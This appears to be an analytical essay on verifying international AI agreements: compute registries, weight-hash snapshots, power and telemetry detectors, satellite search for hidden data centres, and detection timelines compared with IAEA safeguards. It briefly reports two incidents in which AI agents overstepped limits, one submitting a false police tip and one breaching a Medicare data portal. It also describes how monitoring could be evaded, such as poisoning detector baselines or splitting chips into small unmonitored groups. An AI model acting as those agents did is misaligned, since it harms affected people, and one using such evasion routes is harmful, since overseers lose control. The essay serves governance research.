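No international inspectorate for AI hardware exists, so the evidence comes mainly from proposals and laboratory tests, most of which deal with large training runs. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of monitoring: security features inside the chips, taps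 on the network between them, external sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They say each layer might eventually be enough on its own. Their analysis covers thousands of chips working for months, far more than most conversions need.

### Counting declared chips

In the simplest method, owners report how many AI chips they have and where, and inspectors visit to count them and install cameras. This resembles counting fuel elements at a reactor. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. Inspectors could also check the location of new chips by having the chips answer signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. This would probably need stronger security than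 current chips have.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, included such methods in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The draft would require countries to put every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities, update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

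The draft also allows inspections of suspected sites. A country would have to open a site within 24 hours of a formal call, at most 20 times a year. But every member of a council, initially the United States and China, would have to consent to the call, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

A registry shows where chips are but not what they are doing. To check their use, the draft relies on inspectors with continuous access, cameras and several kinds of measurement. If these do not give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, which would stop any agents running on them but also the permitted tools.

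### Weight snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out a way to check what chips have been computing, and many later proposals build on it. Training adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, and Shavit's scheme uses these as fingerprints:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip records a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes at all.
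2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer shows which training run produced those weights, and the two sides re-run parts of it to confirm that the record is genuine.

A developer should find it very hard to invent an innocent record, because the weights depend on the exact data and settings.

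Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to check for a 90% chance of doing so within 30 days of the run's end, if each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. For a run that lasts 30 days and uses a small share of the developer's chips, the formula is approximately

checks per month ≈ 2.3 × C ÷ (0.95 × n)

C is the number of chips the developer owns, n is the number that took part, and 0.95 is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot in 30 days. A developer with 100,000 H100s, all running at full speed, gives these results:

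| Size of the forbidden run | Chips used for 30 days | Checks per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | About 60 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | About 630 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 39 | About 6,300 |
| 10²² FLOP | 4 | About 63,000 |

Monitoring the largest training runs is manageable. Shavit estimated that monitoring runs of 10²⁵ FLOP across 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. For a run of 10²² FLOP, however, inspectors would have to make 63,000 checks a month at a single developer.

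Shavit's 30-day target is as long as the IAEA's goal for plutonium metal, but it starts when the training run ends, so inspectors could meet it and still find a finished model. They could catch a run earlier by searching for a fraction of the forbidden amount of training, but each tenfold reduction in the amount they search for requires about ten times as many checks, as the table shows.

The scheme is a design with open problems, and chips would need new software to take the snapshots. Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 also lacked the security features the scheme requires.

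### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors could also ask for an account of all the work a data centre has done. In the scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator keeps a log of what each chip did, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared work to check the log. If the log is accurate and covers nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues would add power meters or similar sensors to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total.

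The re-running would have to be done on computers that both sides trust not to leak the developer's models and data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list several unsolved technical problems, including how to detect code and data designed to pass the test. Neither report gives a detection time, which would depend on how often inspectors checked the accounts.

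Accounting also works much better for large violations than for small ones. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 H100s and that inspectors can account for 99% of a month's work. The remainder is

10,000 × 720 hours × 1% = 72,000 H100-hours, or about 10²³ FLOP

This is almost eight times the chip time that Together AI used to train DeepSWE. A large reprocessing plant has the same problem, since 1% of its plutonium is enough for several bombs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small uses of AI could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

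### Power and network measurements

Electrical measurements can reveal training much sooner, because training a model draws power in a different pattern from running a finished one (inference).

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. A detector trained only on recordings of permitted work (inference and idle time) raised an alarm when the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that counted towards the result, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

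Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other work using readings that chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time across nine types of chip, and five seconds of data worked almost as well as thirty. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest types of disguised work that were not in its training data.

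These results are impressive, but a real data centre would be harder to monitor. Kimpson tested one chip with one small model, and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. The false alarm rate would also matter more at scale. If every chip in a data centre of 10,000 produced one false alarm per 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour

They could require alarms from several chips at once, which would work for large training runs but could miss a small one. The three seconds also cover only the first alarm, and someone would still have to find out what the chip was doing.

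Both methods depend on trustworthy data. Kimpson found that if the recordings of permitted work secretly contain training, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Rahman and Tajdari's method assumes that the operator cannot switch off or falsify the readings. Preventing this would take special hardware if the operator owns the chips.

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of watching for them. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that text can pass but training across several groups becomes very inefficient. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. But each group could still train models on its own, and Together AI used half that many chips to train DeepSWE.

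### Telling a tool from an agent

All these methods are much better at recognising training than at recognising an agent. The control loop that runs a model as an agent does not change the model's weights, so a snapshot of them would look the same if the model were only answering questions. The chip is doing inference in both cases. An agent uses more tokens per task, but a popular chatbot also uses many tokens because it has many users, and a power meter does not show which task the tokens belong to.

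Baker and colleagues think that two of their six layers might work for small-scale use, because both show the code and data that pass through the chips. In principle, inspectors could look for signs of a control loop, such as commands in the model's output followed by their results in its next input.

One of these layers is on-chip reporting. The chip would start only with approved software, which would log what it does and sign the log with a secret key. Some AI chips already have basic versions of the necessary features, but Baker and colleagues doubt these are secure enough against a determined state. Scher and colleagues expect an adequate version to take two to five years to develop, and then longer to reach chips in use. The other is a network tap, a separate device that intercepts data between chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version of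 a secure add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

The table below compares the methods. Its last column is inferred from what each method observes, because none of the tests was designed to separate tools from agents.

| Method | Time to detection given in the proposal or test | Can it recognise training? | Can it recognise an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | None; registers updated every 90 days | No | No |
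| Weight snapshots and training records | Within 30 days of the run's end | Yes | No |
| Re-running declared work | None | Yes | Only in work the operator declares |
| Power and other chip readings | Seconds | Yes | No |
| On-chip reporting | None | Yes | Possibly |
| Network taps | None | Yes | Possibly |

Reading the inputs and outputs of a commercial AI service would expose its customers' private data. A partial solution is to let an approved program examine the data inside a protected part of the chip and release only a yes-or-no answer. Someone would still have to write the test the program applies and decide, for example, whether a chatbot that runs one web search before answering counts as an agent.

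The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues largely avoids this question because it targets the training of more powerful models. Its definition of training excludes methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so a control loop would not count as training, however capable the resulting agent was. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that no one is creating a new AI system than that an existing one is not doing something dangerous.

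### Two delays when developers had their own logs

AI companies already have much of the information that inspectors would want, since they run the models and can keep the logs. Two incidents in 2026 suggest that access to logs does not guarantee quick detection.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That delay includes the time Anthropic took both to notice the tip and to tell the police, so detection alone took at most two months.

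In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to a November article in the Australian magazine Information Age, the government did not learn of the breach until September, two to four months later. OpenAI could report the breach only after finding it, so this delay too is an upper limit on detection time. The company may have found the breach quickly and reported it slowly, or the reverse.

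The total delay matters most to someone outside the company. Inspectors with direct access to the logs could remove the delay in reporting, but they would still need to pick out one harmful action among a vast number of ordinary ones. These two cases show that an agent can act on outside systems for weeks or months before the people affected hear about it, even when a large, well-funded developer operates it. They do not show how long such delays typically last, because incidents that companies catch within minutes are less likely to make the news.

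### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Inspectors must know where the chips are before they can take any of the measurements above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how finding them becomes harder as sites get smaller. It concludes that a system of controls would fail at finding hidden chips before it failed at tracking new chips or monitoring known ones.

The estimates depend mainly on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Removing that heat requires cooling towers or large chillers that would look out of place on a building that size. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

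A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. With 100, all the equipment fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and nothing distinctive shows on the outside.

Joshua Clymer wrote a computer program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and its results fit this pattern. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, but the cooling explanation makes the result plausible.

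Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate one by one. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about 0.1 megawatts, which is normal for any of the world's millions of medium-sized businesses.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable from outside and say that detection gets much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may do better.

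Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long a search would take. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks, are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis starts from Scher and colleagues' draft, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

### Tracing chips to their owners

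Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips and their memory, so governments could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips already in use are harder to trace.

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only about 15%, although it looked only for large sites. It attributed about 1.1 million of the 4.5 million untraced chips to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them small known companies.

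Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Not all of them are necessarily hidden, since public data may simply be incomplete. But if a million chips really were outside any control, their owners could form

1,000,000 ÷ 16 = 62,500 groups of 16

with each group just small enough to stay outside the draft treaty's monitored facilities. For a search aimed at one enormous data centre, a million missing chips sets an upper limit on its size. For a search aimed at small conversions, it leaves far too many possible sites.

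### What 16 chips can do

Under the draft treaty, anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own it, but many companies and university departments could afford it.

The draft also limits training. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP beforehand and get approval. New models could not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of models that existed before the treaty could not exceed 10²³ FLOP. The last limit matters most for conversion because it covers fine-tuning open models that people have already downloaded.

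At the speed assumed earlier for training on H100s, 16 of them perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day

They reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²³ in about 181. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days to 10²² FLOP because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast. Either way, an unmonitored owner could pass the reporting threshold within weeks.

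An appendix to the draft compares these times with a plan for registering existing clusters. The times to 10²³ FLOP below are ten times the appendix's figures for 10²²:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | Year 2 |
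| 1 | 117 days | 3 years | Never |

The plan starts with the largest clusters, which is sensible for a treaty against very powerful new models. But in every row, a cluster could reach 10²² FLOP before its planned registration. The plan also conflicts with the draft's text. The text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the appendix projects that registration will continue into the second year.

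The training limits would probably make little difference to conversion. All seven published runs compared earlier used less than 10²³ FLOP. Six used less than 10²², so their developers would not have had to report them.

Most other proposals are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, only four of which limit training. Three of those four would ban training runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. One of the three, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would also require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however much computing they use. Such a rule could in principle cover conversions, but the regulator would still need to find out about them.

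Lowering the thresholds would subject more conversions to the rules but make violations harder to find. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips partly because smaller clusters are hard to locate, though they would let the treaty's technical staff reduce it to 8. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, five or six chips could do next year what takes 16 today. For this reason, the draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient training methods.

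### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

People can reveal what sensors miss, including a project's purpose and plans not yet carried out. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the most readily available layer because they need no new technology. An informant who had seen the software could also say whether it was a tool or an agent, which most of the hardware methods cannot determine.

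The draft treaty would protect informants from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Inspectors could interview researchers. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would each assess for themselves whether others were complying, and could intercept communications, recruit informants and watch the black market in chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

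How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, chip suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk, but an engineer who fine-tunes a model on 16 chips in an office may not need to tell anyone. So Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods would reliably detect small-scale use.

No one can set a detection time for an informant. A worried colleague might report a project before it starts, or years after it ends. Inspectors learned of Iraq's crash programme only after a defection, more than four years after the work ended.

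### Workstations and gaming computers

The smallest conversions do not need specialised data-centre chips. A gaming computer can run a small model with a control loop, and may be able to fine-tune one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and Shavit's scheme does not cover them. Rahman and Tajdari included three consumer chips in their tests, but only to see how well the classifier worked on different hardware.

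The reasons are partly moral. Shavit wrote that enforcing rules on such machines would mean policing people's personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Without such monitoring, others would probably learn of a conversion on a home computer only if the computer's owner told someone or the agent did something they noticed.

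## Whether detection could come before an AI conversion is finished

A warning helps only if someone can still act on it. For a rule that permits AI tools and forbids AI agents, this means that

time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < conversion time

Confirming means establishing that the holder really is making an agent, and responding means stopping the work. Combining the estimated conversion times with what monitoring can detect gives these rough results for three holders:

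| Holder and method | Conversion time | Time to detect | Is there time to respond? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centre, reinforcement learning | About 6 days | Seconds | Yes, if inspectors confirm it within days | Time to confirm |
| Declared data centre, control loop | Minutes to hours | Unknown | Probably not | Whether monitoring can recognise an agent |
| Hidden site of 1,000 chips, existing model | Hours to days | Probably months or years | No, unless someone finds the site first | Time to find the site |
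| Hidden site of 1,000 chips, new general model | 5 to 6 months | Probably months or years | Possibly | Time to find the site |
| Workstation with a downloaded model | Minutes to hours | Possibly never | No | Conversion time |

In a declared data centre, sensors could detect training almost at once. If inspectors then took a day to confirm that nobody had approved a six-day run, five days would remain to stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point, so stopping the run would be simple. But fine-tuning on 16,000 recordings would take only about seven hours on 64 H100s, so the same one-day check would end about 17 hours after the fine-tuning had finished. A control loop involves no training, so power sensors would not reveal it. On-chip reporting and network taps might, but neither method is ready.

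Late detection is still more useful for AI than for nuclear material, because cutting a building's power stops a finished agent that runs only on the chips there, but does nothing to a finished bomb core. This advantage lasts until someone copies the model to a computer elsewhere.

Investigators would first have to find a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that between about 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres have room for at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. Checking 100 of them a week would take between three months and almost six years, and a hidden site might not be among them. The search could succeed in time if an informant reported the site while workers were still installing the chips. If the holder had to train a new general model and investigators found the site after three months, two or three months would remain before the conversion was finished. In 2006, the UN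 Security Council took ten months to impose sanctions on Iran after the IAEA's Board voted to report it.

Faster monitoring would not help with the workstation, because its owner can add a control loop in minutes, before anyone could finish investigating.

Brundage (2025), in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, compares how fast AI could change in dangerous ways with Iran's "breakout time", the time Iran would need to build a weapon after deciding to. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep this at about a year. Brundage, who also co-wrote the report by Baker and colleagues, thinks that some important changes in AI might take hours, minutes or seconds, while the most dangerous activities might take months or more. The estimates for tool-to-agent conversion cover most of that range, so a single timeliness goal would not suit every case.

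### A response window that shrinks over time

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar test to an agreement between two countries to pause the development of more capable AI. If one country secretly resumes, the other has to find out and restart its own research before the cheater overtakes it:

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the leader. The follower does some research of its own but makes 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. It learns less as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

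During the pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore catch up faster. After a year of compliance it needs 8.61 months, and after two years it needs 5.74. If the cheating began on the first day of the pause, a ten-month detection delay would leave two months to respond. If it began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader about six weeks before the cheating was detected.

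Gan also asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. The model measures monitoring by the average number of discoveries it would make each month if a country were cheating:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Discoveries a month needed to deter cheating | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
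| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

The limit is about 0.056 discoveries a month, because more monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. The agreement lasts 18.9 months, until catch-up time falls below 6.89 months and the required rate passes this limit. If restarting research takes two months, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and if the cost doubles, the countries never agree. A commitment by both countries to the same verified safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's illustration, it extends the agreement to 25.5 months.

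Deterrence in this model requires surprisingly little detection. The chance of catching a cheater in time follows the same formula as for random nuclear inspections. At the start of the pause it is

1 − exp(−0.0319 × 12) ≈ 32%

That is enough to deter a government that weighs its options as Gan assumes, because getting caught leads back to a race that both sides would rather avoid. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10%, to match the 90% detection probability that the IAEA often aims for, would take about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what the countries would pay for.

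The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that every discovery is genuine and that being overtaken is a strategic defeat. But in Gan's simulation, the original leader can be overtaken and still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

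Gan's model describes a race between countries developing advanced AI, not the conversion of a tool into an agent, so its estimates in months do not apply to a workstation or a hidden site. But conversion times could shrink in a similar way. If training needs keep falling threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a general model that now takes about 167 days to train on 1,000 H100s would take 56 days next year and 19 the year after. An AI inspectorate would have to revise its figures every year or so, whereas the IAEA has kept its estimate for plutonium metal for decades.

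### Confirmation and secrecy

Confirming an alarm requires access, and access reveals more than whether someone broke the rules. Brundage calls part of this difficulty the "last mile" problem. In 2025, governments largely agreed on how much uranium Iran had enriched, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, inspectors might know exactly how many chips a company has but not whether it has disabled an important safety feature.

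In *Proving the Negative*, published in the magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley's example is a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs. To check a declaration, inspectors might want to know how a data centre's chips are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. That information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or which sites do military work.

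Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can make the problem worse, because AI systems can draw conclusions from harmless-looking records, including those a rival stored years earlier.

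Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

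Daley's argument applies even more strongly to a rule about agents. A power meter can show that a chip is training a model while revealing fairly little else. To recognise a control loop, a verifier would have to read the model's inputs and outputs, including trade secrets.

Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected side can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Technical experts from both sides should also test the methods together before negotiating positions become fixed, and governments should agree in advance on a rapid challenge process and on penalties. Daley acknowledges that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody has shown that such protection works against a determined state. Speed also matters, because finding a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

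### Nothing goes missing when someone copies a model

Nuclear accountancy depends on material not being in two places at once. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 500 kg, 492 kg remain. An AI model is a file of weights, and copying it leaves the original intact. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Its owner could give copies to a hundred people and still pass an inspection of the original.

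The equation for material unaccounted for therefore has no useful equivalent for model weights. Inspectors can check a plutonium shipment against the receipt at another plant, but they can't count copies of weights that nobody declared. Deletion is just as hard to verify, because an owner who erases one copy in front of inspectors may have another. There is also no limit on how many agents can be run from one file, whereas a state needs about 8 kg more plutonium for each additional bomb.

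Chips are easier to count, but a conversion does not use them up. After fine-tuning a model, the holder still has all the chips and can return them to permitted work. Such a conversion is more like temporarily misusing an enrichment plant than stealing fuel.

Baker and colleagues draw partly on the IAEA's distinction between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. Inspectors could try to do both for chips, by counting the declared ones and searching for others. For model weights, they could check that a declared file is genuine, but they could not list every copy once the file has left its developer's control.

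*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent of the centrifuges that nuclear inspectors can count or the isotopes they can measure. Judging what an AI system can do may also require an inspector about as capable as the system, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb.

Some IAEA methods do not depend on a balance, however. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI versions and described three in detail:

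| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public information | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers about computing use, audits and incidents | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of a data centre's hardware | Low |

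The IAEA's database collects new items twice a day and uses AI to rank them by relevance, and analysts then check them by hand. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company. Voluntary reporting would need the companies' consent, and the hardware list would need a central authority with the power to demand it.

These ratings describe how easily someone could introduce each tool, not how quickly it would detect a violation. The public database is the easiest to build, but it would reveal a small conversion only if someone published evidence of it. The hardware list would cover chips, memory, storage and cooling systems. Even a perfect list would show that a data centre has enough storage for a model, but not which models are stored there or where else copies exist.

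Krawec's broader recommendation is more promising. The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with public information, and inspectors of AI development could do the same. If a company declared 5,000 chips but shipping records showed 8,000, inspectors would have a reason to investigate even if they knew nothing about its models. These comparisons would work better for companies that buy thousands of chips than for someone with a workstation.

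### A fleet instead of a single agent

A weak agent on one workstation may not be the harm a rule most needs to prevent. An AI inspectorate could set a threshold like the IAEA's significant quantity. If the serious danger came from many capable agents working at once, inspectors could tolerate small conversions and look for the hardware needed to run that many agents.

If the significant quantity is 10,000 capable agents and each occupies a whole H100, the fleet would be in the range that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable from outside. Someone would also have to acquire the chips, which could give investigators months of warning before the first agent started work.

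Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. They say that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. Brundage thinks an inspectorate could track the ten largest data centres, but expects the top 100 to be much harder to track and the top 1,000 harder still.

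If the remaining 1% share applied to the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, about 200,000 chips would be outside large data centres, enough for 20 fleets of 10,000. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

Falling computing needs would weaken the argument further. The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite applies to training, but if the hardware needed to run an agent of a given ability fell as quickly, the same fleet would shrink as follows:

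| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power | What a searcher could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1.1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 4 | 120 | 0.12 MW | Little more than ordinary air conditioning |

A threshold ten times higher would delay this by only about two years. Scher and Thiergart write that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. They add that a state might be able to generate that much power in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce a similar amount.

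The fleet also does not have to be in one place, because agents can work separately and exchange short messages. An owner could divide 10,000 chips into

10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 groups of 16

and keep each group just within the unmonitored limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Cochran and Paine raised the same concern about small diversions from several nuclear plants. Buying and running 625 sites would leave more records and involve more people than a workstation would, so sales records and informants might reveal the fleet even if satellites did not.

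A defender of the fleet argument could reply that permitted systems will improve too, so a fleet that is dangerous today may be easy to defend against in four years. The AI Futures Project also judges secret projects relative to permitted ones. Its follow-up post, *Plan A* (2026), estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make the rapid improvement of AI about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A small secret project would then fall further behind over time. But the group remains substantially uncertain about such projects. A comment under the post quotes the group's estimate that, with a year's head start, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

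The fleet argument is therefore fairly strong for harms that require scale, such as a secret programme to develop more powerful AI, at least while such work needs a lot of computing power. It is weak for harms that one capable agent could cause, as when a single OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal.

### Control before conversion

If inspectors cannot detect a conversion in time, governments could instead control what makes the conversion possible. Cochran proposed keeping plutonium and HEU out of most countries for the same reason.

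New chips are the easiest to control. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking new chips failed, governments could halt production. Unlike a search for hidden sites, these controls would still work if dangerous systems needed fewer chips, although thieves would then need to steal fewer. Secret chip factories might eventually become feasible, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider this unlikely in the next few years.

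Chips already in use are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that, under their draft treaty, a country with existing chips could break the agreement too quickly for others to respond. If governments decommissioned those chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft treaty does not require this because Scher and colleagues wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI. They hope strong verification and political will can make up for the shorter warning.

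Governments could also control the weights of capable models, but they would have to do so early, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, since afterwards governments would also have to control how people run it. Developers would have to prevent theft too, and the AI Futures Project is unsure how soon anyone could tell whether they can.

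A provider could control a tool's weights without banning the tool by offering it only as an online service. A customer could still put a control loop around the service within minutes, but every request would pass through the provider's computers. The provider could look for the pattern of commands and results that an agent produces, then close the account. For customers without a capable model of their own, the situation would be closer to the declared data centre than to the workstation, because someone could still switch the agent off after the conversion. However, the provider would have to examine its customers' requests, and people could no longer run the best tools privately on their own machines.
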